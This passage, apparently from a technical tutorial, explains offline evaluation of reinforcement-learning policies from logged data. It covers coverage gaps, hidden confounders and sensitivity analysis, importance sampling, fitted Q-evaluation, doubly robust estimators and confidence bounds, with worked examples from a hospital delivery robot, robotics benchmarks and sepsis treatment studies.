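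An overall average would have hidden the problem with severe cases, so auditors should break the error down. The error can also differ by type of action. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.157 for the choice of tool and 0.050 for the choice of style in logs from an AI health coach.

### What thin coverage rules out

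The log contains no pass-throughs beside a stretcher, so we can't tell from it what would follow one. A pessimistic learner would probably wait, but not because of any evidence. Steier explains that if the people in the data never reached a state that the best policy would visit, no algorithm can reliably work out what to do there without further assumptions about how the environment behaves.

Thin data are easier to misread than missing data. Suppose nobody fell in any of the 150 pass-throughs in crowds. A standard rule of thumb is that if an event didn't happen in n independent trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which is 2% here. The robot would go through 900 times in the same 1,500 crowds, so even with no falls in the log, it could cause up to about 18.

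A log with thin coverage can also be enough to estimate a policy's value but not to check its ε-value alignment. Estimating the value requires data only along that policy's path. ε-value alignment compares that value with the best policy's, and finding the best policy requires data along its path too. If the log covered the robot's behaviour well but contained no waiting, an evaluator could estimate the robot's −3.8 but could not tell that it falls short of the best policy by 1.8.

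### How a good treatment comes to look harmful

Even data with perfect coverage can lead to the wrong answer if there is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influences both what people did and how things turned out. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of clinicians, who act on what they see and what patients tell them, though little of this is entered in the electronic record.

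Suppose a doctor sees 600 patients whose records are identical. Half of them look gravely ill, and the doctor gives an aggressive treatment to two thirds of these and one third of the others.

| Appearance (not in the log) | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 | 55 (55%) |
| Less ill | 100 | 90 (90%) | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Everyone, as in the log | 300 | 210 (70%) | 300 | 225 (75%) |

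The treatment raises survival by five percentage points in both groups. But two thirds of the treated patients were gravely ill, compared with one third of the untreated, so a larger share of the treated patients died. An analyst who has only the bottom row will conclude that the treatment lowers survival by five points. An offline agent would learn to stop treating, even with a good reward such as survival. If the doctor treated everyone, 75% of these patients would survive, compared with 70% if the doctor treated no one.

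More records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. Pessimism doesn't help either, since both actions appear 300 times. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that conservative training deals with gaps in coverage but not with confounding, which needs a causal adjustment.

The bias can also make an action look better than it is. If operators went through crowds mainly when somebody waved them on, the log will contain few complaints about going through, but a robot that can't recognise a wave will cause more.

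*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden factors that the demonstrator could see from those that nobody saw. Factors that nobody saw act as noise and create false correlations. If the demonstrator saw the factor, earlier events may reveal it. For example, a doctor who thought a patient looked gravely ill may have ordered extra tests an hour earlier, and those orders are in the record.

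### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Analysts can't adjust directly for a variable they don't have, but they can use *sensitivity analysis* to estimate how strongly it would have to influence decisions to overturn a result. Namkoong and colleagues express this strength as a number, Γ (gamma). For two patients with the same recorded history but different hidden facts, Γ is the largest ratio between their odds of treatment that the analyst allows, so Γ = 1 means no hidden influence. The doctor treats gravely ill patients at odds of 2 to 1 and the others at odds of 1 to 2, so Γ = 4.

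*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) uses a different ratio, which compares the odds given the hidden facts with the average odds for everyone who has the same record. The average odds in this example are 1 to 1, so the same doctor has a Γ of 2. Values of Γ from different studies can be compared directly only if the studies define it the same way.

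Under Kallus and Zhou's definition, the possible range of survival is easy to calculate for a single decision. If Γ is at most 2, each patient's chance of treatment was between 1/3 and 2/3, so each treated patient represents between 1.5 and 3 of the 600. If the doctor treats everyone, survival is highest when the 90 treated patients who died each have a weight of 1.5, which gives 135 deaths and 77.5% survival. It is lowest when they each have a weight of 3, which gives 270 deaths and 55% survival. The same calculation gives a range of 62.5% to 81.25% if the doctor treats no one.

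These ranges overlap widely, so we can't tell from the log which policy is better. They begin to overlap at a Γ of only 1.2, when the doctor's chance of treating varies between about 45% and 55%. So a very small hidden influence could account for the apparent harm, even before allowing for sampling error.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes acting on such ranges by choosing the policy with the best worst case. With Γ at 2, this rule would treat no one, because a worst case of 62.5% is better than one of 55%. That would be the wrong choice for these patients. The rule limits how bad the outcome can be, but it can't supply information missing from the log.

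Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions, to choose Γ. An auditor can get a sense of scale by removing an important logged variable, such as blood pressure, from the model of the doctors' decisions and seeing how much the predicted odds change. A result is fairly safe if only a hidden influence much stronger than that variable could overturn it.

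### Sequences of decisions

Hidden causes do far more damage when they influence repeated decisions. In a toy example from Namkoong and colleagues, treatment has no effect, and half the patients have a hidden trait that determines who recovers. With their Γ at 4, the doctor has a two-thirds chance of treating a patient who will recover and a one-third chance of treating one who won't, at every decision. Among patients who got the treatment every time, those who recover outnumber the others by 2 to 1 after one decision and by 32 to 1 after five. After five decisions, an evaluator would estimate a recovery rate of 97% for constant treatment and 3% for no treatment, however many patients the log contained.

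Namkoong and colleagues therefore restrict the hidden influence to one known decision, such as the choice of antibiotics on admission when staff afterwards follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulated sepsis ward with up to five decisions, they set the hidden influence to Γ = 5. With their method, they could still show that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, whereas a cruder bound stopped being informative at 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, a hidden influence of 2 caused standard evaluation to rank the worse of two plans higher. The new bounds showed that an influence of that size could account for that plan's entire apparent advantage.

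The researchers designed both simulations to satisfy the one-decision assumption, and they report that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten steps. The delivery robot wouldn't satisfy the assumption, because somebody could wave an operator through at any crowd.

Kallus and Zhou study decisions that continue indefinitely, and their method instead requires that past actions not affect the hidden factor. A patient's socioeconomic status would usually meet this requirement, but an unrecorded side effect of earlier treatment would not. In their simplest test, the chance of an action varied between 25% and 75% depending on the hidden factor, while the logged actions were evenly split. This corresponds to a Γ of 3, and at that setting their bounds contained the true value in every version of the environment they tried.

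In a simple linear model, *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) finds that the worst-case bias grows in proportion to the number of steps if the environment is stable, but can grow exponentially if it is unstable. Kallus and Zhou recommend using sensitivity analysis to decide where to investigate further, collect more data or run a randomised trial, not to replace that work.

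### Variables that disappear at deployment

Sometimes the log contains a confounder that the deployed agent won't have access to. The law may forbid a medical tool from using a patient's socioeconomic status, or a robot may lack a camera that its operators had. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Developers often delete the confounder's column before training, which turns a solvable problem into one of hidden confounding.

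Suppose a nurse did record which patients looked gravely ill, but the deployed system can't use the note. If the analyst deletes it, every patient appears to have had a 1/2 chance of treatment, every treated patient gets a weight of 2, and the treatment looks harmful again. Kim and colleagues instead weight each decision by

π(action | what the agent will see) / π_b(action | everything in the log)

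where π is the new policy and π_b is the doctor's. The new policy ignores the note, but the estimate of what the doctor did still uses it. For a policy of treating everyone, the weight is 1/(2/3) = 1.5 for gravely ill patients and 1/(1/3) = 3 for the others. The 120 and 90 treated survivors then count as 180 and 270. Together they make 450 out of 600, which is the correct 75%. The same method gives the correct 70% for treating no one. It depends on the log containing everything that influenced both decisions and outcomes, so one more unrecorded factor would bring the original problem back.

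Kim and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 synthetic episodes of five decisions each, with three variables withheld at deployment. When those variables had more influence, deleting them led to worse policies, and the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value far more often than they should. The corrected method learned policies nearly as good as those learned with every variable available at deployment.

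Even when the estimate is correct, the agent still lacks the missing information. To measure how much this lowers a policy's value, Kim and colleagues split the logged data in two. They use the first part to learn one policy with the missing variable and one without it, then compare the policies' estimated values on the second part. They tested this in a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, withholding a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers. Deleting the variables did little harm to learning there, but having the subtype at deployment raised the policy's value by 6.05 on average (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53). The other five variables made almost no difference. The selection procedure selected the subtype in only 58.7% of repetitions even when it was free to collect, so a single negative result is weak evidence that a variable is useless.

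The hospital could run the same comparison for any camera feed that its operators had but the robot will lack. If the loss is large, fitting the robot with a camera may be better than training it more.

### Careless, biased and half-informed people

An average can hide large differences between operators. Their 10% could come from ten people who each go through 10% of the time, or from eight who do so 2% of the time and two who do so 42% of the time. To tell which, an auditor can add the operator code to the model that predicts held-out actions. If this improves predictions for corridors of the same kind, the operators are following different rules. The auditor can test the time of day in the same way. If operators go through 4% of the time for most of a shift but 34% of the time in its last fifth, the extra pass-throughs probably reflect haste.

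Namkoong and colleagues cite research showing that doctors over-extrapolate from past experience and that psychological factors affect bail and parole decisions. Some biases also depend on whom the decision affects. An auditor can check whether a patient's ethnicity or language still helps predict treatment after the model accounts for the recorded medical facts. If it does, the cause may be bias or an unrecorded medical fact, so the auditor has to ask the clinicians.

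A habit that everyone shares at all hours produces no such contrast, so the auditor has to find it by comparing what people do with what they approve of on reflection. The hospital could mix 50 recorded pass-throughs with 50 waits and ask operators and visitors which were acceptable. If operators reject 30 of their own pass-throughs, most of the pass-throughs in the log are probably shortcuts.

Clumsy demonstrations are hard to spot when the task succeeds. Delayed video and awkward controls make operators overshoot, pause and correct themselves. In the Maniformer study, policies trained on demonstrations with detours reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. When 80% of the data contained detours, the robot took 29% longer to do its work. An auditor can detect the problem by measuring path length, pauses and duration, but shouldn't discard every slow run, because operators sometimes take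 a detour to get a better view.

Careless raters also give inconsistent answers to repeated questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who has a 95% chance of preferring waiting will give matching answers about 90% of the time, while one who guesses will match half the time. Over 40 repeated questions, the first rater would match on about 36 and the second on about 20.

Even careful raters can judge only what the video shows. If it comes from the robot's front camera, a visitor who steps back into a side doorway may never appear, and the round gets a good score. The auditor can compare the ratings with the logged number of displaced people. If rounds with two displaced people score as well as rounds with none, the raters either didn't see people being displaced or didn't mind. Showing a second group of raters ceiling-camera video of the same rounds would help the auditor tell which.

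Missing ratings also need checking, and the health-coaching study reports them alongside its calibration errors. If only annoyed or delighted visitors rate the robot, the average describes only those visitors. An auditor can test for this by trying to use the rest of the log to predict which rounds received a rating.

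## Estimating a policy's results from logged data

Once the log has passed its audit, an evaluator can use it to estimate how well the new policy would do. If the robot could run, the evaluator could send it on a thousand rounds and average the returns. Offline, the evaluator has to estimate that average from a thousand rounds steered by operators. The methods for this all assume that the log records whatever influenced both the operators' choices and the outcomes, so a hidden confounder can bias any of them.

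### Reweighting the operators' choices

The oldest approach is *importance sampling*, which treats the log as a biased sample of the robot's own behaviour and weights each logged action to correct the bias. Each logged pass-through counts six times, as in the coverage audit. The robot waits 40% of the time and the operators waited 90%, so each logged wait should count as 4/9 of a wait.

The derivation is short. A policy's value is the return G of each possible episode τ, multiplied by the probability of that episode under the policy and added up:

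V(π) = Σ p_π(τ) G(τ) = Σ p_b(τ) · [p_π(τ) / p_b(τ)] · G(τ)

The second form multiplies and divides by p_b, the episode's probability under the operators. That turns the sum into an average over the operators' episodes, and the log is a sample of those. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, of each action, and of each move to the next state. The first and last of these are the same whoever steers, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only the action probabilities:

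ρ = π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂) × …

This is the importance weight. The estimate is the average of ρ × G over the logged episodes, and the evaluator can compute it without a model of the corridors. The estimate is unbiased if the operators' probabilities are right and the operators sometimes took each action the robot might take.

Here is the calculation for 1,000 logged rounds with one crowd each:

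| Logged action | Rounds | Weight | Weighted rounds | Training return | Return by human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 900 | 4/9 | 400 | −2 | −2 |
| Went through | 100 | 6 | 600 | 0 | −5 |

With the training reward, the estimate is (400 × −2 + 600 × 0) / 1,000 = −0.8. The operators averaged −1.8, so the robot looks like a clear improvement. With human values, the same rounds and weights give (400 × −2 + 600 × −5) / 1,000 = −3.8, against −2.3 for the operators, so the robot does worse. Both estimates are exactly right for the reward they use, but the evaluator can't tell from the statistics that the training reward is the wrong measure for the hospital.

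The evaluator can therefore reuse the weights with any numeric column in the log. For a column that counts displaced people, the estimate is 0.6 per crowd, six times the hospital's cap. The estimate is −6.2 with the visitors' penalty of −9 and −1.4 with the staff's penalty of −1. But if nobody logged displaced people, no estimator can recover that count.

### What happens on longer rounds

Importance sampling becomes unreliable because the weights multiply along an episode, so a few rounds can determine almost all of the estimate. A round in which the operator went through five crowds has a weight of 6⁵, or 7,776, while a round with five waits has a weight of 0.017.

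The effective sample size, already familiar from the coverage audit, measures the damage. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

n_eff = (Σρ)² / Σρ²

The robot's average squared weight is 3.78 per crowd, so each crowd in the round divides the effective sample size by 3.78.

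*Per-decision* importance sampling reduces the noise. Whether the operator waits at the fifth crowd can't affect what happened at the second, so the reward at the second crowd needs only the first two weights. Each reward is multiplied by the weights up to its own step and no further:

V̂ = average of Σ γ^(t−1) · (ρ₁ × … × ρ_t) · r_t

For 1,000 logged rounds scored by human values and without discounting, the expected figures are:

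| Crowds per round | True value | Effective sample size | Standard error, ordinary | Standard error, per-decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 | 265 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | −7.6 | 70 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −19 | 1.3 | 21 | 6 |

At five crowds, 1,000 rounds have an effective sample size of about one and a third. The per-decision form helps a lot, but an error of 6 on a value of −19 is still too large for a useful comparison with the operators' score of −11.5. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that even in the per-decision form, the variance can easily grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

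The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that the log contains rare rounds in proportion to their probability. About a third of the robot's five-crowd rounds would include four or more pass-throughs. The operators produce such a round about once in 2,200, so a log of 1,000 rounds probably has none. Suppose the log has 591 rounds with no pass-throughs, 328 with one, 73 with two and 8 with three, which is close to the expected counts. Ordinary importance sampling then gives an estimate of −11.3 for the robot, which makes it look slightly better than the operators although it is far worse.

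The effective sample size computed from this log is about 28. This is low, but still too high, because the log is missing the rounds with the heaviest weights, which is also why the estimate is wrong. The average weight is a better warning sign. It should be close to 1 but is 0.66 here, so about a third of the robot's behaviour is absent from the calculation.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds partly corrects for this. This method, called *weighted* or *self-normalised* importance sampling, gives −17.1 on the same log, but it introduces a bias that shrinks as data accumulate. With a single logged round, the weight cancels and the estimate is that round's return, so on average it equals the value of the operators' policy. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) describes the estimate as shifting from the old policy's value towards the new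 one's as the log grows. If the new policy is worse than the operators it learned from, the bias makes it look better than it is.

### Fitting a value function instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids multiplying weights by working one step at a time. It resembles the training loop of offline reinforcement learning, except that the policy stays fixed. For each logged row, the evaluator computes a target

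y = r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

and adjusts Q(s, a) towards it, repeating until the values settle. The sum runs over the actions the robot might take in the next state, weighted by the robot's own probabilities. The estimate is the average of Σ π(a|s₀) Q(s₀, a) over the logged starting states s₀.

On the five-crowd log, FQE in effect starts from the last crowd. Waiting there is worth −2 and going through is worth −5, so the robot's value is 0.4 × −2 + 0.6 × −5 = −3.8. At the fourth crowd, waiting is worth −2 − 3.8 = −5.8 and going through is worth −8.8, which average to −7.6 with the same weights. Three more steps give −19, which is correct, whereas importance sampling gave a wrong estimate from the same log. FQE needs only some pass-throughs at each crowd, rather than a round with all five, and the log has 498 pass-throughs in total.

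This relies on the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Suppose visitors mind stepping aside much more the second time, but the state doesn't record whether they have already done it. FQE will average the two cases in the proportions found in the operators' log, even though the robot makes visitors step aside a second time far more often than the operators did. Importance sampling on whole rounds doesn't need this assumption for the rewards if the action probabilities are right, but it would need an enormous log.

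The other assumption is that the fitted function can represent the true values and has enough data to find them. No operator ever went through beside a stretcher, so Q for going through there is a guess, and each repeated update carries that guess back to earlier states. According to *Importance of Representation Learning for Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation*, several works found that with linear functions the error can grow exponentially with the task's length unless very strong conditions hold. Simple neural networks can diverge, though changes to the network can reduce the problem.

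Evaluating a policy on its own training log can also make it look better than it is. The policy favours actions that a Q-function overrated during training, and a similar network fitted to the same data may overrate them again. Jiang and Li point out that importance sampling and related methods are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the policy depends on the evaluation data. Setting aside part of the log before training removes this dependence, but it doesn't help with situations or actions that are missing from both parts.

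### Using both at once

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with a fitted value and uses importance weights to correct its mistakes. Jiang and Li write it as a recursion from the last step to the first:

V_DR(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · [r_t + γ · V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

V̂ and Q̂ are the fitted values, and the bracket is their error in predicting what happened next. Suppose a fitted model correctly values waiting at −2 but values going through at −4 instead of −5. With one crowd, its estimate for the robot is −3.2. The waits need no correction. Each of the 100 logged pass-throughs was 1 worse than predicted and has a weight of 6, so the average correction is −0.6 and the corrected estimate is −3.8.

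The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the fitted values or the weights are correct. If the fitted values are correct, the bracketed terms average zero, so wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are correct, they correct errors in the fitted values, as they did here. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased. In this example, if the evaluator had also wrongly believed that operators go through only 5% of the time, the weight would have been 12 and the estimate −4.4.

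The correction also reduces the noise, because the weights multiply small errors instead of whole returns. Jiang and Li show that it removes only the noise that comes from the operators' choice of actions. If going through sometimes displaces nobody and sometimes displaces three people, that randomness remains, and the weights still magnify it. Doubly robust estimates therefore also become noisy on long episodes, though at greater lengths than plain importance sampling estimates do.

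*Stationary-distribution correction* attacks the multiplication directly. It weights each logged row by the density ratio from the coverage audit, whatever came before:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(s, a) · r, where w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^b(s, a)

d^π and d^b are the shares of steps that the new policy and the operators spend on each pair, the sum runs over all logged rows, and n is the number of episodes. The formula applies to undiscounted rounds of equal length. In the example, the robot meets crowds equally often whoever steers, so the ratios stay at 6 and 4/9 however long the round is. The effective sample size for 1,000 five-crowd rounds is then about 1,320 of the 5,000 encounters, instead of 1.3 rounds.

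Like FQE, the method needs a state that captures the relevant past. It also needs the ratios, which are harder to find when the policy changes which situations arise. If pushing through brought the robot to the wards earlier, during visiting hours, it would meet more crowds, and the ratios would have to reflect that. A family of methods called DICE finds the ratios by minimising over one function while maximising over another. This optimisation can be unstable, and errors in the ratios directly affect the estimate. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) say in *RoboFQE* that nobody has validated this step on high-dimensional camera images.

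### How low could the true value be?

A hospital deciding whether to release a robot needs a 95% confidence lower bound, say, on the policy's true expected return, not just a best guess. The strictest methods guarantee such a bound for any log size and any distribution of returns within a known range.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of episodes n and the width b of the range in which the weighted returns can fall:

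V ≥ V̂ − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the tolerated chance of error. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance σ² observed in the log for most of the work and leaves the range in a smaller term:

V ≥ V̂ − √(2σ² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Another method is the *bootstrap*, which Hanna and colleagues describe step by step. The evaluator draws n episodes at random from the log, with repeats allowed, and computes the estimate from that sample. After doing this 2,000 times, the evaluator sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and takes the one 5% of the way up. This gives an approximate lower bound, without a guarantee for any finite log.

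With one crowd per round, 1,000 rounds and human values, the bounds for the robot are:

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −4.93 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −4.80 |
| Bootstrap, ordinary weights | −4.27 |
| Bootstrap, self-normalised weights | −3.92 |

The true value is −3.8 and the worst possible value is −5, so the two strict bounds give almost no information. With five crowds, both bounds fall far below −25, the lowest possible value. The largest weighted return is 7,776 × −25, and Hoeffding's bound lies about 7,500 below the estimate. The Bernstein bound lies about 1,700 below it. Kuzborskij and colleagues explain that standard inequalities of this type work poorly for importance weights because a few weights can be enormous. They derive a tighter bound for self-normalised estimates, but only for one-step decisions with a known behaviour policy.

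Jiang and Li likewise say that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice. Hanna and colleagues cite work in which bootstrapping cut the data needed by a factor of ten. They combined the bootstrap with either a learned model of the environment or a weighted doubly robust estimate. In two small simulated tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and steering around cliffs, both combinations came closer to the true value with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling did. Their lower bounds exceeded the true value in roughly 5% of trials or fewer, as intended, though the error rate could be higher with only two episodes. In the cliff task, a model of the wrong form converged to a bound that was too low. A model that erred the other way would have given a dangerously high bound, and more data would not have fixed it.

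The bootstrap can't draw episodes that the log doesn't contain. For the five-crowd log with no round of four or more pass-throughs, it puts the lower bound at about −15 with ordinary weights and −17.6 with self-normalised ones, both above the true value of −19. Hanna and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe", which seems about right, and they prefer exact bounds when safety is critical and there is enough data.

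Strict bounds do work for policies that stay close to the logged behavior. A retrained robot that goes through only 5% of the time has weights of 0.5 and 1.06. Its true value is −2.15, and Hoeffding's bound after 1,000 one-crowd rounds is −2.17. The hospital's pass mark is −2.5 when ε is 0.5, so this robot passes comfortably. A loose bound is often a sign that the policy is too unlike the operators to be validated with this log.

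The same bounds help in choosing between several policies. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to favor the one whose results are most overestimated, and Kuzborskij and colleagues show that this can lead to large losses. They instead choose the policy with the highest lower bound.

### DOPE and the first large comparison

For years, researchers tested each estimator on different problems, so it was unclear which worked best. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi et al., 2021) introduced DOPE, a common set of simulated control tasks, each with a fixed dataset and between 10 and 96 policies of varying quality. Fu and colleagues ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value, then scored each estimator on its average error, how accurately it ranked the policies, and how much worse its top choice was than the best policy available.

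One half of the benchmark was deliberately easy. Its data came from agents that explored widely while learning, and the policies to be evaluated had learned from the same data. The other half used data from varied sources, including human demonstrations with a simulated hand, and its policies had learned separately. No method came close to perfect on any measure, and the rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.69 on the easy half and 0.25 on the hard one.

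FQE and learned models of the environment clearly beat importance sampling and DICE on the easy half. On the hard half, one version of FQE had the lowest error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. On the hardest maze tasks, only importance sampling had a correlation consistently above zero. When the learned model failed, it gave all the policies similar values, while FQE's failures were severe overestimates of poor policies, which are worse in a safety check.

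The estimators' rankings depend on the policies tested. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used policies whose actions were more random, and per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimation were more accurate than in DOPE. More random policies overlap more with the logged data, so fewer importance weights are extreme.

Results on the benchmark have since improved. By early 2025, an energy-based transition model, which is a type of learned environment model, led by a significant margin, according to *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025). A newer idea is to train an estimator on thousands of made-up problems whose answers are known. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a network this way to estimate a policy's value from a log in one pass.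 In problems with a limited number of distinct states and actions, it improved on standard estimators when the log was small and the policy differed a lot from the one that produced the log. Its extra information comes from the made-up problems, so its estimates are most trustworthy when the real problem resembles them.

### RoboFQE and camera-guided robots

DOPE's tasks represent the world with a few dozen numbers, such as joint angles. Robots that rely on camera images are much harder to evaluate, and most recent work tests them in real trials, simulators or *world models*, which generate the video a robot would see. RoboFQE, published in October 2026, uses FQE instead.

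Deng and colleagues changed only two things to make the standard method work. A large pretrained vision network turns the images into features the Q-function can learn from. A second pretrained model uses the last image of each episode to classify whether the task succeeded, because robot logs often don't record the outcome. The evaluator computes the action the policy would take in each logged situation but never executes that action.

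The main test used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions. It has four suites of ten tasks, and the longest suite allows up to 520 steps. For each task, the log held 50 human demonstrations and 25 attempts by half-trained policies. The tested policy was trained by behavioural cloning. On the longest suite, RoboFQE's estimate was off by 5.63% on average, compared with 54%, 59% and 69% for three video world models. On the shorter suites, RoboFQE's error was 2% to 5%, and the best world model's was about 8%.

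Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate as a world model generates one stretch of video after another. FQE doesn't generate video, so it doesn't accumulate these errors. The percentages need careful reading, though, because each success was discounted by 1% per step. On the longest suite, a policy that succeeded 43% of the time had a value of only 0.029. An evaluator who wants the robot's success rate would have to estimate it separately, without discounting.

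A second benchmark, CALVIN, provides such a measure by giving the robot chains of five tasks. The policy actually completed an average of 4.32 tasks per chain. RoboFQE estimated 3.61, and the world models estimated between 1.04 and 1.59. RoboFQE's underestimate grew along the chain because the log had less data on situations that arise late in a chain.

In a small real-robot test, a low-cost arm stacked coloured blocks in three tasks. The log contained 150 human demonstrations and 100 attempts by another policy. Three policies that had not contributed to the log succeeded in 33%, 58.5% and 81% of real trials. RoboFQE's average error was 7.5%, against 10.3% for the best world model and 24.5% for the worst. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true success rates, while no world model exceeded 0.68. The success judge was wrong on one episode in six, so the method tolerates some bad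 labels. With only three training runs per method, the difference in error between RoboFQE and the best world model could be due to chance.

The failures matter more for checking human values, because an evaluator would most like to catch a policy that behaves unlike anything in the log. Deng and colleagues added a policy that acts at random and never succeeds. RoboFQE gave it a positive value on every task, within or above the range of its estimates for the trained policies. On one suite, adding this policy lowered the correlation between estimated and true values from 0.93 to 0.54. No logged episode resembled random behavior, so the Q-function had no relevant data for estimating this policy's value.

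The other failure occurs when the log contains only human demonstrations, as it usually does for human-trained robots. When Deng and colleagues removed the half-trained policies' attempts and left only the demonstrations, the errors rose to between 19% and 31%. People demonstrating a task mostly succeed, so the Q-function was trained on few failures and gave everything too high a value. The world models got worse too. Data that works well for training a robot can therefore be poor for evaluating it. Adding some failed attempts is an easy remedy if the developers can collect them safely.

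### Sepsis, where the estimates met doctors

The most debated use of these methods is in intensive care. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and have to keep adjusting the doses of both. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy learned from hospital records that recommends these doses. They reported that its estimated value was higher than the clinicians' and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites a hoped-for fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

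Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had described the weaknesses of both kinds of evidence earlier that year in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Their co-authors included Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician. The team trained a similar policy on records of 19,275 patients, with a choice among 25 dose combinations every four hours, and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 held-out patients.

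The policy recommended exactly one treatment at each step, so a patient had a non-zero weight only if the doctors had chosen the recommended treatment every time. On average, only 25 patients had non-zero weights. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, though the usual formula for that would give 25 or less. These patients were not typical, because they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

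One of the weighted estimators scored a policy of never treating anyone higher than all the others, including the doctors' own. Only patients whom doctors had left untreated matched that policy, and doctors leave patients untreated when they aren't very ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same effect. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critical patients, so the calculation leaves out those who died, along with their negative rewards. The paper's researchers decided not to use statistical off-policy evaluation for sepsis.

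Learned models gave no better estimates. Gottesman and colleagues' model estimated the policy's value at about 70, on a scale where the average stay would score about 50 if no patient died. To reach 70, the policy would have had to save every patient and discharge them in less than half the usual time.

Comparing matched and unmatched doses also failed as a test of the policy. Plotting mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses gave a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, but a random policy and the never-treat policy gave the same shape, so the curve is not evidence that following the policy saves lives. This happened because sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and because most recommended doses were so small on the scale of the plot that any policy looked much like no treatment.

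Gottesman and colleagues still thought such records were worth using. They advised researchers to inspect the weights, evaluate only policies close to what doctors already do, and let the policy assign probabilities to several options, so that fewer patients have zero weight. They also wanted clinicians to examine the work at every stage. For example, clustering the patients' measurements from different random starts produced policies that agreed on only 26% of treatments, and even a careful final estimate would not reveal this.

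In 2019, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), giving further details of the system and maintaining that it had shown how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations. That claim is more modest and easier to defend than a claim that the system would save most of the patients who now die.

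In the largest recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already on norepinephrine, the standard first one. The problem was narrower, with one yes-or-no decision per hour instead of a choice among 25 dose combinations. They derived the rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 628 more there and on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

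The rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice, and at lower doses of norepinephrine. Its expected reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). The reward combines deaths with blood pressure, lactate, organ function and drug dose, using weights the researchers chose, so the points don't translate directly into lives. In a separate analysis, the odds of death were lower when care matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

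This second result comes from a method similar to the matching comparison that misled earlier work, but Kalimouttou and colleagues did much more to guard against bias. They adjusted for patients' changing condition hour by hour, repeated the analysis in restricted groups, and checked that the method found no effect on an outcome the rule couldn't influence, death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks. They also computed an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, gives it as 1.46. An unrecorded cause could therefore account for the whole association if it made vasopressin more likely and death less likely, each by a factor of about 1.5, which is not a large effect. For example, doctors might hold back a second drug from patients they think are dying anyway.

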